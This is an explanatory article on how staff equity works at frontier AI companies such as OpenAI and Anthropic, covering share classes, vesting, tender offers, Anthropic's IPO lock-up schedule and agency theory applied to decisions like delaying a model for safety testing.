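# Employee stock, IPO payouts and leadership conflicts at frontier AI companies

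## What shares, options and profit units entitle their holders to

Frontier AI companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Two of the best known, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning an ownership interest in a company or a right to acquire one. For years both companies were private, so their shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, and staff could be very rich on paper but unable to spend much of that wealth. Sales arranged by the companies, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, gave staff ways to turn equity into cash. Equity also figures in several disputes over who should lead these companies, and those disputes are easier to follow with an understanding of what it entitles its holders to.

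### Money, votes and the right to sell

Someone who owns an ordinary share in a listed company is entitled to a portion of any dividend, and of whatever is left over if the company is sold or wound up. They can also vote in the election of directors and sell the share almost immediately. These financial, voting and sale rights usually come together, so people tend to talk about "owning stock" as if it were one thing.

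At AI companies, holders often have some of the rights to money, votes and resale without the others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with US regulators before it offers shares to the public, describes one class of share with a full claim on money and no vote, and others with votes and no claim on money. For years, OpenAI's staff held a claim on future profits but no shares. In private companies generally, the right to sell is the one holders are most likely to lack. *Private Company Equity Compensation*, from the financial planning firm Ayco, explains that the securities regulator and the company's own rules both restrict resale, which leaves the stock with little or no market. Staff may also not know what their stock is worth. *Taking Stock of Startup Stock Options* (2023), a law review note, argues for changing US securities law so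 that employees get enough information to value their options and an easier way to turn them into cash.

### The instruments

A share is a unit of ownership in the company. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. It is worth exercising only if the share is worth more than that price. A restricted stock unit is the company's promise to give an employee a free share once certain conditions are met, such as a minimum length of service.

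Suppose one employee has an option to buy a share at $20 and another has a restricted stock unit for one share. If the share is worth $60, the option holder can buy it for $20 and gain $40, while the unit holder receives the full $60 (both before tax). If the share is worth $15, the option isn't worth exercising, but the unit still delivers $15. When the price drops from $60 to $15, the unit holder loses three quarters of the award's value and the option holder loses all of it, unless the price recovers before the option expires.

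Companies normally set an option's fixed price at about what the share is worth on the day of the award. An early employee can therefore have options to buy shares at a few cents each, while a later employee would pay many dollars for the same kind of share.

Young companies mostly award options. Some later switch to restricted stock units that vest only if the employee serves the required time and the company reaches an event such as a stock market listing. The law firm Goodwin (2023) calls these "double-vest" units. Anthropic's units worked this way before its listing. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, most required four years' service, and they also required the registration of the share offering to take effect. Double-vest units can expire. Goodwin pointed out that a company with poor access to capital markets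 might not list in time, in which case employees would get nothing from their units despite years of service.

OpenAI's former profit participation units were claims on the company's future profits. Raines explained in *OpenAI isn't selling equity* (2024) that employees did not have to buy the units, which vested evenly over four years. A unit would pay nothing if the company never made a profit, whereas ordinary stock in a company that has never made a profit can still be valuable because someone may buy the company or it may list. The units had a price because outside investors kept buying them from staff, and OpenAI used the latest such price when it told job candidates what an offer was worth.

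OpenAI's 2019 structure also capped what investors and employees could earn. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times the money they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A reorganisation in October 2025 removed the caps and turned the units into common stock. Newer awards are often restricted stock units, according to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide by a wealth manager that advises OpenAI staff. Sellers of the old units typically paid tax on a capital gain, whereas restricted stock units may be taxed as ordinary income, like salary.

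### Earning equity, and turning it into cash

Vesting is the schedule by which an employee earns the right to keep awarded equity, usually over about four years. Many schedules begin with a one-year cliff, which means that an employee who leaves before the first anniversary keeps none of the award. A quarter of the award vests on that anniversary, and the rest vests monthly or quarterly.

Staff and founders usually hold common stock, while private investors hold preferred stock. Preferred stock can come with a liquidation preference, an amount its holders receive before common holders get anything if the company is sold. If the sale price is very high, this hardly matters, because preferred holders can generally convert to common stock and take their percentage of the proceeds. If the price is low, it may leave staff with nothing. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes an exception, in which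 all holders have owned the same type of stock since the company's 2025 reorganisation.

Dilution is the fall in the percentage of a company that a shareholder owns when the company issues new shares. An employee with 1,000 of 100,000 shares owns 1%. If the company issues another 25,000 shares to an investor, the employee owns 0.8%. Whether the employee's shares are worth less depends on how much the investor paid, because that money now belongs to the company.

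A tender offer is an organised chance to sell shares at a set price, usually while the company is still private. The money goes to the sellers, so the company raises no new capital. Management sets the price, decides who may sell and how much, and approves the buyers, according to *How Pre-IPO Liquidity Is Changing Employee Compensation*, by the equity-software vendor Eqvista. In December 2024, for example, Fortune (2024) reported that the Japanese group SoftBank would buy stock from about 400 current and former OpenAI employees at $210 a share, and that only those who had received their awards more than two years earlier could sell.

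An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock market. The company sells new shares and keeps the proceeds, and existing holders may also sell some of theirs. Anthropic sold 956.35 million shares in its IPO and existing holders sold 23.65 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, so only about 2.4% of the $81 billion went to existing holders. For most of them, the main benefit was being able to sell their shares on the stock market later.

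When existing holders can sell their shares after an IPO depends on the lock-up, an agreement that bars them from selling for a period after the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that this is meant to keep insiders from flooding the market with stock just after the IPO. The terms can differ between groups. Anthropic's employees could sell a small part of their holdings on the first day, while its co-founders had to keep most of theirs for a year.

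### Who runs a company

Shareholders own a company, but they don't run it. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* gives that job to the board. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without a reason. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders who want to remove a chief executive therefore have to persuade the board or replace it, and a chief executive who wants to keep the job needs the board's confidence or influence over who sits on it.

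Directors don't have to own stock unless the company's documents require it. The certificate of incorporation, a company's founding document, can give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. Most of the unusual governance at AI companies depends on these rules, which allow a body with little or no financial stake to fill most of a board's seats. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the company's directors through a class of stock that carries no right to money.

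According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and care means finding out the relevant facts before deciding. Chief executives and other officers owe the same duties. Judges rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made loyally and carefully, but they examine a sale of control more closely. Under the 1986 *Revlon* ruling, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for its stockholders.

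### How a public purpose changes the duties

Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's operating company, are both public benefit corporations, a for-profit form that Delaware has allowed since 2013. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires their directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

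This requirement is weaker than it may sound. A director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve that decision. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking the balance. Directors also owe the public no duty that a member of the public could enforce in court. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in 2024 that this corporate form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". It protects directors from their shareholders when they put safety ahead of profit, but does little to make them do so.

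The first court ruling on these duties came in July 2026. The case concerned a privately held public benefit corporation that needed capital and took it from two existing investors, on terms that would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, and Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot have the best price as their only aim, even when they are selling control. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the plaintiffs mainly complained that the committee had not properly tested the market for a better offer. The court found this insufficient because it concerned only stockholders' money, while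 the committee had to weigh other interests too. (Simmerman and Greecher's law firm also worked on Anthropic's listing, though nothing in their account looks slanted by it.) Employees with common stock in such a company would probably struggle to sue over a disappointing price if the directors had informed themselves and had nothing personal at stake. The ruling is a single decision by a trial court, and it left open whether judges should examine these sales more strictly.

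Directors' duties are further removed from shareholders' interests when a nonprofit controls the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its board kept control when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. After they fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, OpenAI's chief strategy officer reportedly told one of them, Helen Toner, that voting for the firing had violated her duties. But Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that her duty under that structure was to humanity at large.

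The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. When the 2025 reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's stock, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors together with current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The owners of about three quarters of the equity therefore appointed no directors. Nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, so they owed one set of duties to a charity and another to a company with shareholders.

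### Whose interests may part

New staff hold mostly unvested equity that the company awarded at a recent, high price. They gain only if the company keeps growing and they keep their jobs. Long-serving colleagues may hold vested stock from when the company was worth a small fraction as much, and some could afford to retire immediately if they were allowed to sell. Former staff keep what they earned but receive no more, and they depend on management for a chance to sell while the company stays private.

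Founders tend to have the largest personal holdings, often with extra votes, and much of their reputation depends on the company. Directors may own a great deal of stock or none. Altman, who is both a director and the chief executive, took no equity in the reorganised OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors may hold preferred stock, and usually have stakes in many companies, so they can take risks that could wipe out most of an employee's savings. Charitable owners have a purpose besides the value of their shares. A higher share price gives the OpenAI Foundation more to spend on its mission, but that mission may someday require a decision that lowers the price.

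## How much stock AI labs award and when staff can sell it

The paper wealth of staff at a private company is the number of shares they own multiplied by the latest price an investor paid per share. The price may be very different by the time they can sell.

The date of the sale also affects what a holder wants from the company. Someone who can sell next month gains from a high price then, even if it collapses afterwards. A holder who must wait a year gains nothing from a brief rise, and may prefer spending that hurts this quarter's results but makes the company more valuable later. An employee who has already sold everything has no financial reason to care about the short-term price or the company's later value.

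### The size of the awards

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis published that December. The newspaper calculated this from financial figures that OpenAI had shown to investors and a workforce of about 4,000. OpenAI's average was about 34 times that of 18 large technology companies in the year before each went public, adjusted for inflation. Those companies had all listed in the previous 25 years, and their data came from Equilar, a firm that tracks pay.

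OpenAI's stock awards equaled about 46% of its revenue for the year. The average in the comparison group was about 6%, and Google's figure before it went public was 15%.

An average like this can be far above what a typical employee gets, because a few researchers with enormous awards can pull it up. It is also an accounting cost, generally based on the stock's value when the company awarded it, so the employee may end up with far more or far less. OpenAI's other shareholders bear most of that cost through dilution, and the company doesn't pay out $1.5 million in cash for each employee.

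The Information reported that OpenAI had also set aside about 10% of its equity for future staff awards. That stock would be worth about $50 billion at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. Some of it will go to people OpenAI hasn't hired yet.

Anthropic's pool was similar in proportion to the company when it listed. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a repost of market commentary, reports 2.05 billion shares reserved for future awards, about 11% of the company when all options, units and reserved shares are counted. Employees already held 1.77 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.07 billion unvested restricted stock units. At the IPO price of $83, the options were worth about $142 billion more than they would cost to exercise, and the units were worth about $89 billion. The source isn't ideal, but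 its share counts are consistent with the $1.5 trillion valuation that other outlets reported.

Competition for a small number of researchers explains part of these sums. In June 2025 Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta employees that this was misleading, because the company had made offers of that size only for a few senior roles and they weren't simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that summer that a 24-year-old researcher had accepted about $250 million from Meta over four years.

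Meta also had the advantage of being publicly traded, so its employees can sell their shares soon after they vest. Private company stock with the same value on paper is less useful to a candidate, unless they expect its price to rise or expect a chance to sell it soon.

OpenAI responded partly by letting new staff earn equity sooner. It had already cut the wait before a new employee's first equity vests from the usual year to six months, and in December 2025 it told staff it would drop the wait entirely. The Wall Street Journal reported that the aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before earning any stock. The change weakens one reason to stay through a bad first few months, but it doesn't make it easier for staff to sell their shares.

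### Selling while the company is private

Until their company goes public, staff mostly depend on tender offers to sell their stock. These offers can fall through. OpenAI's staff had reason to fear this in November 2023, when the board fired Altman while a sale was pending.

In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former employees with at least two years' service, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million. The price matched that of the March 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $61.5 billion. The buyback would cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars of its own money, whereas outside investors pay in most tender offers.

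The effect of the two limits depended on how much stock an employee held. Someone with $5 million of shares could sell a fifth of them, for $1 million, while someone with $50 million could sell only $2 million, or 4%. Both would have enough for a deposit on a house, but the richer employee's wealth would still depend almost entirely on Anthropic's share price.

OpenAI's sale in October 2025 was much bigger. Staff sold $6.6 billion of stock at a valuation of about $500 billion, according to tportal's Croatian news report *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?*. The stock sold was about 1.3% of the company.

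A few months later, Anthropic arranged for employees to sell stock to outside investors at a $350 billion valuation. The investors wanted to buy $6 billion of stock, but employees offered less. Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation* cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the sale said this was because employees were holding on to their shares ahead of the IPO.

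Employees had reasons to keep their shares. The tender price was fixed, the company's valuation had risen more than fivefold in about a year, and a listing would probably let them sell at the market price. Some long-serving staff had also been able to sell up to $2 million of stock in the previous year's buyback, so they may have had less need of cash. Employees who turn down a fair-sized offer for their stock are betting on the company, and they know more about it than most outside investors do. But people who have spent their whole careers at one fast-growing company can also be too optimistic about it.

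In this case, employees gained more by waiting to sell. The German article *Anthropic Aktie* lists the share price in each funding round, adjusted for a later split: $5.61 in early 2025, $25.91 in early 2026 and $58.90 in early summer 2026. At the early 2025 price, an employee who sold the maximum of $2 million in that year's buyback gave up about 356,000 shares, worth nearly $30 million at the IPO price. If the 2026 tender price was close to the early 2026 funding round price, the IPO price was about 3.2 times as high.

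These comparisons leave out the risk. The employee who sold in 2025 had cash that a later fall in the share price couldn't take away, and could have bought a home or changed jobs without worrying about how Anthropic did. The colleague who kept their shares was richer on paper by November 2026 but could still sell only a small part of them.

### The terms of Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The company also increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million and gave the underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, an option to buy another 147 million. They used the whole option, which brought the total sold to 1.127 billion shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed two days later.

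Rank-and-file staff sold no shares in the offering. Freedom Bunker reports that each of the seven co-founders was selling about 3.38 million shares. Together, those make up all the shares that existing holders sold. Each co-founder received about $280 million before fees. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, each kept a stake worth more than $18 billion at $78 a share, so they sold less than 2% of their holdings.

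Anthropic itself raised about $92 billion from the public offering, before fees. It also sold roughly $26 billion of non-voting stock privately. *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia bought $10 billion of that stock at the IPO price. The new shares make up about a tenth of the company's 13.4 billion outstanding shares. Existing holders' percentage stakes therefore fell by about a tenth, but the company now has nearly $118 billion more in cash.

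### When Anthropic's staff can sell

Employees other than the co-founders could sell 10% of their shares from the first day of trading. They can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results since listing. After that, Mint reports, most of them must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction under US securities rules that sets the number of shares, timing and price in advance.

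The regulator requires at least 30 days between setting up such a plan and the first sale, but Anthropic is making many of its employees wait 60. Someone who signs a plan with a 60-day wait on 1 March 2027 can't sell under it before 30 April, and can't change it in the meantime because of worrying news or something they hear at work.

Senior executives often use preset trading plans, but companies rarely require them for ordinary staff. Most large technology companies instead ban trading at certain times, such as just before results, and let employees choose when to sell during the rest of the year. Teresa Greenip of Aspiriant, who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that preset plans could make it easier for executives to discuss the company's finances with staff. Employees who hear about a poor quarter can't rush to sell, so telling them creates less risk of insider trading.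 But employees also have less control over when they sell, and may watch the price fall for two months before their first sale.

Press accounts of the release dates seem to contradict one another, mostly because they cover different people. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives these figures from the final prospectus:

| Date | Maximum number of shares released |
|---|---|
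| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion |

The 315 million shares in the first row belong to directors, officers, and current and former staff and consultants, excluding the co-founders. The releases from 15 December are for investors who bought before the IPO and own less than 0.5% of the company, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Employees get no new opportunity to sell on that date, although many headlines treated it as the day "insiders" could start selling. The next opportunity for employees is the release in the last row. Mint's "first quarterly results" and MarketWatch's annual results are the same event, because Anthropic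 will publish its final-quarter and full-year figures for 2026 together.

The share counts are consistent with this reading. If 315 million shares are 10% of what staff hold, 35% is about 1.1 billion, or roughly two thirds of the 1.7 billion released after the annual results. Financial Express printed slightly different counts, such as 316 million for the first day and 299 million for 15 December, because it used an earlier version of the prospectus, written when Anthropic planned to sell only 825 million shares.

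Sources also disagree slightly on whether staff could sell their 10% only on the day of the IPO or at any time from then on. A sale by Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, suggests they could also sell later. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* reports that Rao sold 830,000 shares on 27 November, at an average of $90.60. This was 29% of the shares Rao owned directly, but the 10% limit probably applied to a larger total, because the lock-up also covers options and stock units.

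The co-founders must wait longest, holding most of their shares until Anthropic publishes its third-quarter 2027 results or a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% once the company publishes its first-quarter results, or on 17 May 2027 at the latest.

### What the schedule means for 10,000 shares

Suppose an employee had 10,000 vested shares on the day of the IPO. This is what they could sell, and what each part would fetch before tax at the lowest price so far, $73.85, and at the price on 4 December, $126:

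| When the employee can sell | Shares | At $73.85 | At $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 19 November 2026 | 1,000 | $73,850 | $126,000 |
| After the results for 2026, in early 2027 | 3,500 | $258,475 | $441,000 |
| Later, through a preset plan | 5,500 | $406,175 | $693,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | $738,500 | $1,260,000 |

On 4 December, then, this employee was a millionaire who could have raised at most $126,000.

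Both prices come from the first few weeks of trading. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, reached $115 and closed the day at about $97, 17.1% above the IPO price. They closed at $88.30 the next day, fell below $83 on the fourth day of trading and later reached a low of $73.85. They then recovered to close at $121.04 on 3 December and were trading at $126 a day later. Finanzen.at partly links the recovery to Nvidia's decision on 23 November to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, which helped lift AI stocks generally. That decision, over which Anthropic's employees had no influence, may have changed the value of their savings by more than a year's salary.

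An employee who sold 1,000 shares at the opening price got $111,500, about a third more than the $83,000 a co-founder got for the same number in the IPO itself. At the low, the employee's shares would have brought in less than $83,000. The employee could not sell the other 9,000 shares while they lost and regained hundreds of thousands of dollars in value.

The employee's next sale comes shortly after the annual results, so they have a particular interest in how investors react to those results. The co-founders can't sell again until around May, and even then can't sell most of their stock. Disappointing annual results would hurt them less if the company recovered by the end of 2027. Investors who bought in the IPO can sell whenever they like. All of these people own stock with the same claim on Anthropic's money, but they might choose different times for an expensive training run or an awkward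 announcement.

### Whether later releases push the price down

Michael Kramer, the investor who wrote the MarketWatch column, argues that the releases could hold down the share price for a year. Investors bought only about 8.4% of the company in the IPO. The number of tradable shares could rise from 1.127 billion to about 2.75 billion by 2 February, and far more will follow. If many holders sell and demand stays the same, the price should fall.

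These are maximum figures, though, and some holders will keep their stock, as Anthropic's staff did in the spring. Investors have also known the dates since the prospectus came out, so a sensible buyer would already have allowed for them. *Anthropic Aktie* argues that the price could fall before anyone sells, because the market knows that supply will grow and that nearly all the early holders have large profits to take. So far that hasn't happened. The price rose by more than half from its low in the run-up to the 15 December release.

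SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, also chose a staggered lock-up for its IPO in June 2026. Its first release, in August, more than doubled the number of shares trading publicly, and another 12.9 billion are due to follow by the middle of 2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic's supply of publicly traded shares could more than double over a similar period after its listing, but in five steps. Smaller steps make heavy selling on a single day less likely, but they also make employees and early investors wait longer for some of their money and create many more dates for investors to worry about.

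Staff who wait to sell can lose out if the share price falls, as it did at the AI chipmaker Cerebras, which listed in May 2026 at $185 a share. Kramer, quoted in Financial Express, says the stock stayed around its IPO price for a while, then fell at the end of September as holders became free to sell. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that the shares had dropped sharply within six months of the listing, which hurt employees who had held on. It's hard to say how much the lock-up contributed, since new listings generally did poorly that year. Neil Wilson of Saxo Bank, cited by Gulf News, counted eight of the ten largest US listings below their offer price on 18 November, with an average loss of 23.1%. Anthropic's staff did well by refusing to sell in the spring, but employees who did the same at most of those companies probably regretted it.

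### OpenAI's listing date

OpenAI is still private, so its staff have no share release schedule to plan around. Reports and statements about when it might go public have changed several times.

In autumn 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) recounts that the company might file with regulators as early as the second half of 2026 and had discussed raising at least $60 billion. That November, however, chief financial officer Sarah Friar said a listing was not in the company's near-term plans, according to Patria.cz's *Anthropic plánuje v příštím roce IPO*. Both accounts can be true, since a company can prepare for a listing long before it decides to go ahead.

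Altman was similarly noncommittal in June 2026, after news of Anthropic's plans. He told CNBC that OpenAI intended to go public but was in no rush: "We'll do it when it makes sense." The remark appears in bbcstreaming.pages.dev's *AI giant Anthropic plans to sell shares in US*, an unofficial copy of a BBC report. OpenAI had been due to go public later in 2026, Business Today reports, but by the time Anthropic listed, Altman had said that OpenAI was delaying its own listing to address safety concerns. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, published the week Anthropic listed, put the likely date at 2027 or later.

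Safety may well have been the main reason. A listed company has to publish results every quarter, and investors who dislike them can sell at once, which could make it harder to hold back a product that isn't ready. But a chief executive would rather cite safety than weak demand for the shares, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to be careful. AI stocks fell sharply in November, and by early December MarketBeat was listing worries about OpenAI's revenue among the pressures on the whole sector.

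The delay in listing matters most to staff who want to sell soon, because they have to wait for the next tender offer. An employee who joined in October 2025, with stock awarded at a $500 billion valuation, has had less chance to sell than a long-serving colleague who sold shares that month and can wait more easily. The newer employee also doesn't know when a listing will provide a chance to sell.

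## When owning stock gives people the same interests and when it does not

Two people's interests are aligned on a decision if it makes both of them better off or both of them worse off. To check, work out what each would gain or lose if the company went ahead, compared with what would happen if it didn't. If one would gain and the other would lose, their interests conflict. (AI researchers use "alignment" for something else, namely getting an AI system to act as people intend.)

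Two shareholders can have the same interests in one decision and conflicting interests in the next. If two Anthropic employees own 10,000 shares each, both gain when the company signs a profitable contract. But when Anthropic bought back stock with its own money in 2025, employees who were selling gained from a high price, while colleagues who kept all their shares would have gained from a low one because it would have left more money in the company. Whether stock aligns the interests of staff and investors therefore depends on the decision.

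Stock changes only an employee's financial interests, and the employee may also care about status, friendships at work, or whether the company's product is dangerous. People with identical interests can still disagree about facts. Two employees with the same holdings may argue over a launch because one expects it to raise the share price and the other expects a scandal. Better information could settle that argument, but it won't settle one between an employee who is selling next month and one who can't sell for two years, because their interests differ.

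### Why owners and managers want different things

A company's managers won't always do what is best for its shareholders. Economists call this the agency problem. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on their behalf and lets the agent make some of the decisions. In a company, the shareholders are the principals and the managers are their agents.

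Jensen and Meckling's main example is a founder who runs a company and owns all of it. If the founder spends a dollar of the company's money on a nicer office, the founder is a dollar poorer. After selling 5% of the stock, the founder loses only 95 cents for each dollar spent, so a slightly nicer office becomes worth buying. As the founder's stake shrinks, other shareholders pay for more of the office. Jensen and Meckling thought that lost effort probably mattered more than luxuries, since a manager with a small stake has less reason to take on the trouble of a new venture.

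Even very valuable stakes in the largest AI companies are small percentages of the company. At the IPO price, each Anthropic co-founder's stake was worth about $19.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). That is about 1.3% of the company. If a co-founder wasted $1 million of Anthropic's money, their stake would lose about $13,000, and an employee with 10,000 shares would lose about 55 cents.

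Shareholders can pay to monitor managers, and managers can pay to reassure shareholders, for example by hiring independent auditors. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of these two expenses and any remaining loss. They also showed that the founder bears these costs if the people buying shares are well informed, because they expect some waste and pay less. By the same logic, if investors in Anthropic's IPO expected its managers to hold back profitable models for safety, they paid less per share, and the existing shareholders bore the cost.

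Safety is hard to fit into this theory, though. Jensen and Meckling assumed that outside owners care only about their wealth, and their list of things managers might enjoy at the owners' expense includes charitable donations. On that view, delaying a model to protect the public is a perk for the manager. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. A manager who rushed out an unsafe model to lift the share price before selling stock would be a better example of a disloyal agent than one who delayed it.

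Jensen and Meckling also warned against treating a company as a person with intentions. A company's actions result from contracts and bargaining among people who want different things. In a dispute over a release date, asking what each of those people would gain or lose is more useful than asking what "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" wants.

### Why rewarding one goal can hurt another

When a job has several parts, giving people a bigger stake can lead them to neglect the parts that aren't rewarded, even though it seems an obvious remedy for the agency problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) illustrates this with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a factory worker paid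 a fixed sum per item may make more of them but let the quality slip or neglect the machines.

In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The worker's pay is

*pay = b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂*

where *b* is a fixed wage, *x₁* and *x₂* are the measured results of the two tasks, and *a₁* and *a₂* are the rates of reward. Suppose nobody can measure the second task. The employer then has to set *a₂* at zero, and any reward for the first task gives the worker a reason to take time from the second. The more the second task matters, the lower *a₁* should be, and the best contract may be a fixed wage with no reward for either. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure part of the work well.

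At an AI lab, revenue, release dates and benchmark scores are easy to measure. It's much harder to tell whether a safety team missed a dangerous ability in a model, because the harm may come years later or never. Paying bonuses for shipping on time could therefore draw effort away from safety, just as critics of test-based pay for teachers feared it would draw effort away from skills that tests don't measure.

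Stock is a broader reward than a bonus like that. Its price depends on what investors expect the company to earn over many years, so a known risk of lawsuits or lost customers should lower it. But investors can't account for a danger they haven't heard about, and they have no financial reason to consider harm to other people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to somebody on a fixed wage. A lab could do this by paying its safety testers in cash, or by having outsiders who own no stock in the company do the testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has championed independent evaluators working inside AI labs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

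### What a delay would cost three employees

Suppose a listed AI lab is considering whether to delay a model for more safety testing, and announcing the delay would cut its share price from $100 to $80. One employee has 10,000 restricted stock units about to vest. Another has 10,000 vested options with an exercise price of $90. A long-serving colleague sold 9,000 of their 10,000 shares at $100 and now has 1,000 shares and $900,000 in cash.

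If the share price fell from $100 to $80, the unit holder would lose $20 on each unit, or $200,000, which is 20% of their award. The option holder could have made $10 on each option, or $100,000 in total, by exercising at $100, but would make nothing by exercising at $80. The colleague who had sold most of their shares would lose $20,000, about 2% of their cash and stock together.

All three lose money, so by the definition above their financial interests are aligned against the delay. But some would probably fight it much harder than others. The colleague might accept a $20,000 loss for a small improvement in safety, while the option holder might feel that the company was taking away a year's savings.

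Who gains from a delay can depend on when employees sell. Suppose the extra testing makes the model more reliable and the share price reaches $110 a year later, when it would have stayed at $100 without the delay. The table shows how much each employee gains or loses from the delay, before tax, if they sell everything at once.

| Holding | Sells now, at $80 | Sells in a year, at $110 |
|---|---|---|
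| 10,000 stock units | −$200,000 | +$100,000 |
| 10,000 options with a $90 exercise price | −$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| 1,000 shares | −$20,000 | +$10,000 |

Two people who each own 10,000 units would have opposite interests if one had to sell now, perhaps to pay for a house, and the other couldn't sell for a year. Lock-ups can create this kind of conflict within a single company.

How much an employee loses when the price falls also depends on vesting. If only half of the 10,000 units are about to vest and the employee plans to quit before earning the rest, the immediate loss is $100,000 instead of $200,000. Staff who are due a new award may even gain from a temporary fall in the price. If the company promises $200,000 of stock, an employee receives 2,000 units at a price of $100 but 2,500 at $80. If the price then returns to $100, the extra 500 units are worth $50,000.

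Options can also make people more willing to take risks. Suppose the lab could take a risk that would send its shares to either $140 or $60, with equal chances. The average is still $100, so the unit holder would neither gain nor lose on average. The option holder would make $500,000 if the price rose and nothing if it fell, for an average of $250,000, compared with $100,000 if the lab played safe. The option holder may still not want the gamble, because most people dislike putting much of their wealth at risk. For this reason, *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) describes the overall effect of options on a cautious chief executive as ambiguous in theory.

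Most options at Anthropic probably don't encourage gambling in this way. Their average exercise price was a small fraction of the IPO price, so they gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do. An option awarded near the top of the market is much more like the one in the example.

### What studies of staff ownership found

If stock changes how ordinary employees behave, companies that spread it widely should perform differently from those that don't. *Sharing Ownership via Employee Stock Ownership*, a review of more than 50 large studies, concluded that employee ownership was associated with better results on average but didn't produce them automatically. The more detailed studies give some idea of when it helps.

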